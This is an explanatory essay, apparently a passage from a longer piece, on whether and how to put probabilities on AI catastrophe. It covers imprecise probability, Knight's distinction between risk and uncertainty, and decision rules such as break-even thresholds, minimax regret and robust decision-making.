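In 2007, intelligence analysts were virtually sure that a Syrian reactor was part of a weapons programme, but they could not find the programme's other parts and reported low confidence. President Bush decided not to attack. The reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, so there was time to learn more. In 2011, the head of the CIA team searching for Osama bin Laden put the chance that he was living in a particular compound in Pakistan at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%.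 President Obama had asked for more evidence the previous autumn. He ordered a raid in the spring, when his officials had run out of practical ways to get more evidence and waiting increased the chance that the occupants would leave.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also gave 223 national security professionals hypothetical decisions, such as whether to raid a compound with a 60% or 75% chance of holding hostages. They randomly varied what the professionals read about the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the prospects for learning more. Each of the three separately affected their answers. The experiment shows that officials can use this information, but not that it improves their decisions.

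By these standards, Narayanan and Kapoor rate forecasts of AI catastrophe poorly on both the evidence and the range of opinion. The prospects for learning more may not be good either. The sceptics and worried forecasters who met in 2023 expected that little of what they might learn by 2030 would bring their views closer together. If they are right, waiting for a better estimate has limited value, and poor evidence is not by itself a reason to delay.

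### Should precision match the evidence?

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that evidence has a weight as well as a direction. A new fact may raise or lower a probability, but either way it gives the conclusion a more substantial basis. He also doubted that every probability has a numerical value, or that two probabilities can always be compared.

Later writers turned such doubts into a theory of imprecise probability, which represents one person's belief as a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. For a coin known to be fair, every member says 50%. For an untested coin, the members' answers might cover everything from 0 to 100%. When evidence arrives, each member updates by the ordinary rules.

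A single probability and a range lead to different betting decisions. Someone who puts a catastrophe at exactly 5% has one fair price, $5, for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. With a range of 1% to 20%, they would buy only below $1 and sell only above $20, and could refuse to trade at prices in between. The statistician Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory behind such ranges, defended suspending judgement in this way. He wrote that when information is scarce, we cannot expect to find a uniquely reasonable course of action by reasoning.

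Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people's choices fit no single probability. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. A person who gives blue a probability range of 0 to two thirds, and who prefers known odds, can make both choices consistently. Defenders of single probabilities usually regard these choices as a mistake. Another explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage.

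Ranges are also useful when nobody knows to what extent two failures share a cause. If two defences each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is between 0 and 10%, and the chance that at least one fails is between 10% and 20%.

However, a very wide range can prevent learning. If evidence is ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival, a range of 1% to 50% for the first hypothesis becomes 9% to 91%. A range of 0 to 100% does not change, because it includes starting probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 100%. Someone who says the risk from AI could be anything has the same problem. Walley accepted this as a consequence of modelling complete ignorance, but pointed out that a slightly narrower starting range can lead to useful conclusions.

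The philosopher Adam Elga raised another difficulty with ranges in 2010. Suppose a person is offered two bets on an untested coin, one after the other. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a profit of $5. A person who gives heads a range of 0 to 100% has no clear reason to accept either bet alone, and might refuse both. Some decision rules for ranges forbid refusing both, as Elga later acknowledged, but those rules have odd results in other cases.

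A range also leaves out how plausible its different parts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin's comparison of two tennis matches. We know nothing about the players in the first match, while in the second we know that one player is far better but not which. We might put the first server's chance of winning at 0 to 100% in both matches, but in the second we also know that the true chance is near 0 or 100%. Gärdenfors and Sahlin therefore attach a measure of reliability to each probability in the range.

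### Is there a true probability to estimate?

In 1921, the American economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where people can measure the probabilities, as with throws of dice, from "uncertainty", where no one can. On this view, a number given for the probability of an AI takeover doesn't measure anything.

Spiegelhalter argues that almost no probability is an objective property of the world, which makes Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty harder to draw. Forecasters can check a predicted temperature against a thermometer, but no instrument measures the probability of rain. He allows a few possible exceptions, including quantum events, well-made dice and genetic inheritance. When he asks audiences for the chance that a coin will land heads, he sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show that even their answer of 50% depends on trusting him.

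Spiegelhalter still uses probabilities and tests them against results. He relies on a theorem that de Finetti published in 1931. Under this theorem, someone whose probability for a sequence of events does not depend on the order of the events should act as if each event had the same unknown chance of happening. Spiegelhalter concludes that probability probably does not exist, but that it is often useful to act as if it did. In *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, Costa (2026) objects to this "as if" because de Finetti denied only that probability is an objective property of the world.

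The theorem is of little use for a one-off catastrophe such as an AI takeover. A takeover is not part of a sequence, so an analyst would first have to decide which other events are interchangeable with it, which is the reference class problem again.

In *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), Gelman accepts that probability does not exist, but in the same sense that straight lines do not. He argues that all mathematical models are constructions, which people improve by comparing predictions with reality. If he is right, the problem with a probability of AI takeover is that few observations could reveal an error in it, not that it is subjective.

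Spiegelhalter and Hauke Riesch distinguish five levels of uncertainty in *Don't know, can't know* (2011). Three lie inside a formal model: which event will happen, what values the model's parameters have, and which model is right. The other two concern the model's known and unknown inadequacies. A range of yearly rates for nuclear war covers uncertainty about a parameter, but it cannot cover a route to war that nobody has thought of. Spiegelhalter advises professionals to always state how confident they are in their own analysis, as reported in Financial Accountant's *The surprising power of ‘I don’t know’*.

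### May a government act on a guess?

Opponents of giving a number doubt that politicians will heed the caveats attached to it. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* argues that reducing uncertainty to simple risk figures seriously overstates how much confidence a policy deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective estimates of AI risk "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They cite Lina Khan as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because she put the risk at only 15%.

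Their main objection is political. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of an AI model has to justify the ban to the people who lose by it, and cannot do so by saying that experts guessed 10%. They therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and favour policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

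A reader replied below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would probably increase the danger, as the two also claim. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they should also help if it is high. This objection seems right. A rule about who must justify a policy may be fair, but it does not reduce the danger.

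Another reader noted that policy depends on what an intervention would change. The chance of a deadly asteroid impact may be close to zero because people would deflect the asteroid, so a low probability is no reason to cancel the deflection. For AI, "no precautions" is hard to define, because companies already try to make their products controllable so that they can sell them.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what such forecasts are meant to achieve. People make predictions for small talk, for attention or to build a reputation, as well as to make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He retells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast could have missed the important question of whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

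### Deciding with less than a probability

A break-even threshold reverses the usual question. Instead of asking how likely a catastrophe is, the analyst asks how likely it would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. If the policy costs *C*, removes a fraction *f* of the risk and the catastrophe would cost *L*, the policy pays for itself when the probability without it exceeds

*p*\* = *C*/(*fL*).

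The table uses invented policies for the next ten years and a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | $1 billion | 5% | 0.02% |
| Compulsory testing | $20 billion | 10% | 0.2% |
| Strict limits on AI development | $2 trillion | 40% | 5% |

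For compulsory testing, the threshold is 20 billion/(0.1 × 100 trillion), or 0.2%. At constant rates, the forecasts in the previous section imply a ten-year risk of about 0.05% for the superforecasters, 0.8% for the LEAP experts and at least 10% for Hubinger. The comparison is rough because the forecasts describe different outcomes, but all three would justify emergency planning. Only the superforecasters' figure would rule out testing, and only Hubinger's would justify strict limits. People who disagree by a factor of 200 can therefore agree on the cheapest policy. Gowers, who says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk, can support more research without contradicting himself.

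The threshold depends on the other inputs. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people and the analyst values each life at $10 million, the loss is 80 times as large, and the threshold for strict limits falls from 5% to 0.06%. If the analyst gives extinction an infinite cost, every threshold falls to zero, and any policy that slightly reduces the risk seems worth any price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward justifies believing in God. They also expect strict limits to increase the risk, in which case no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the limits.

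Some people would ask only how much a policy changes the probability of a catastrophe, without estimating the probability itself. A comment quoted in *probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset* imagines a decision maker who wants to halve the odds of a bad outcome, whatever they are. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reports that Yudkowsky wrote about fighting for changes in the odds and never tried to give an absolute number. This approach is enough for choosing between two policies with the same cost, but not for deciding whether either is worth paying for, since halving a risk of 10% does far more good than halving a risk of one in a million.

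Minimax regret needs no probabilities for the scenarios. A policy's regret in a scenario is the difference between its result and the best result available in that scenario. The rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The next table gives average costs in trillions of dollars. In the "dangerous" scenario, the catastrophe is certain unless a policy prevents it.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Limits backfire |
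|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Compulsory testing | 0.02 | 90.02 | 0.02 |
| Strict limits | 2 | 62 | 102 |

With only the "safe" and "dangerous" scenarios, the largest regrets are 38 for no new policy, 28 for testing and 2 for strict limits, so strict limits are the minimax regret choice. But strict limits might cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, perhaps by giving a more reckless developer the lead. Adding that scenario raises their largest regret to 102 and makes testing the minimax regret choice, even if everyone thinks the new scenario is a thousand times less likely than the others. Minimax regret provides no way to decide which scenarios to include, and because it ignores probabilities, that decision can greatly affect the result.

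Robust decision-making, developed largely at RAND, is a method for finding policies that work acceptably under many different assumptions. Analysts simulate each policy in thousands of possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, revise it and repeat. In the testing example, they might vary the probability of catastrophe from 0.01% to 10% and the share of the risk that testing removes from 1% to 20%. If testing removes 20% of the risk, it pays for itself whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, but if it removes only 1%, the risk has to exceed 2%. A government would learn from this that research into how well tests work could be worth more than another survey about the probability of catastrophe.

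The method cannot determine which futures to simulate or what counts as acceptable. If analysts report that a policy succeeds in 90% of the simulated futures, readers may take this as a 90% chance of success. That reading is correct only if every simulated future is equally likely, and the analysts chose the method because they did not know how likely the futures were.
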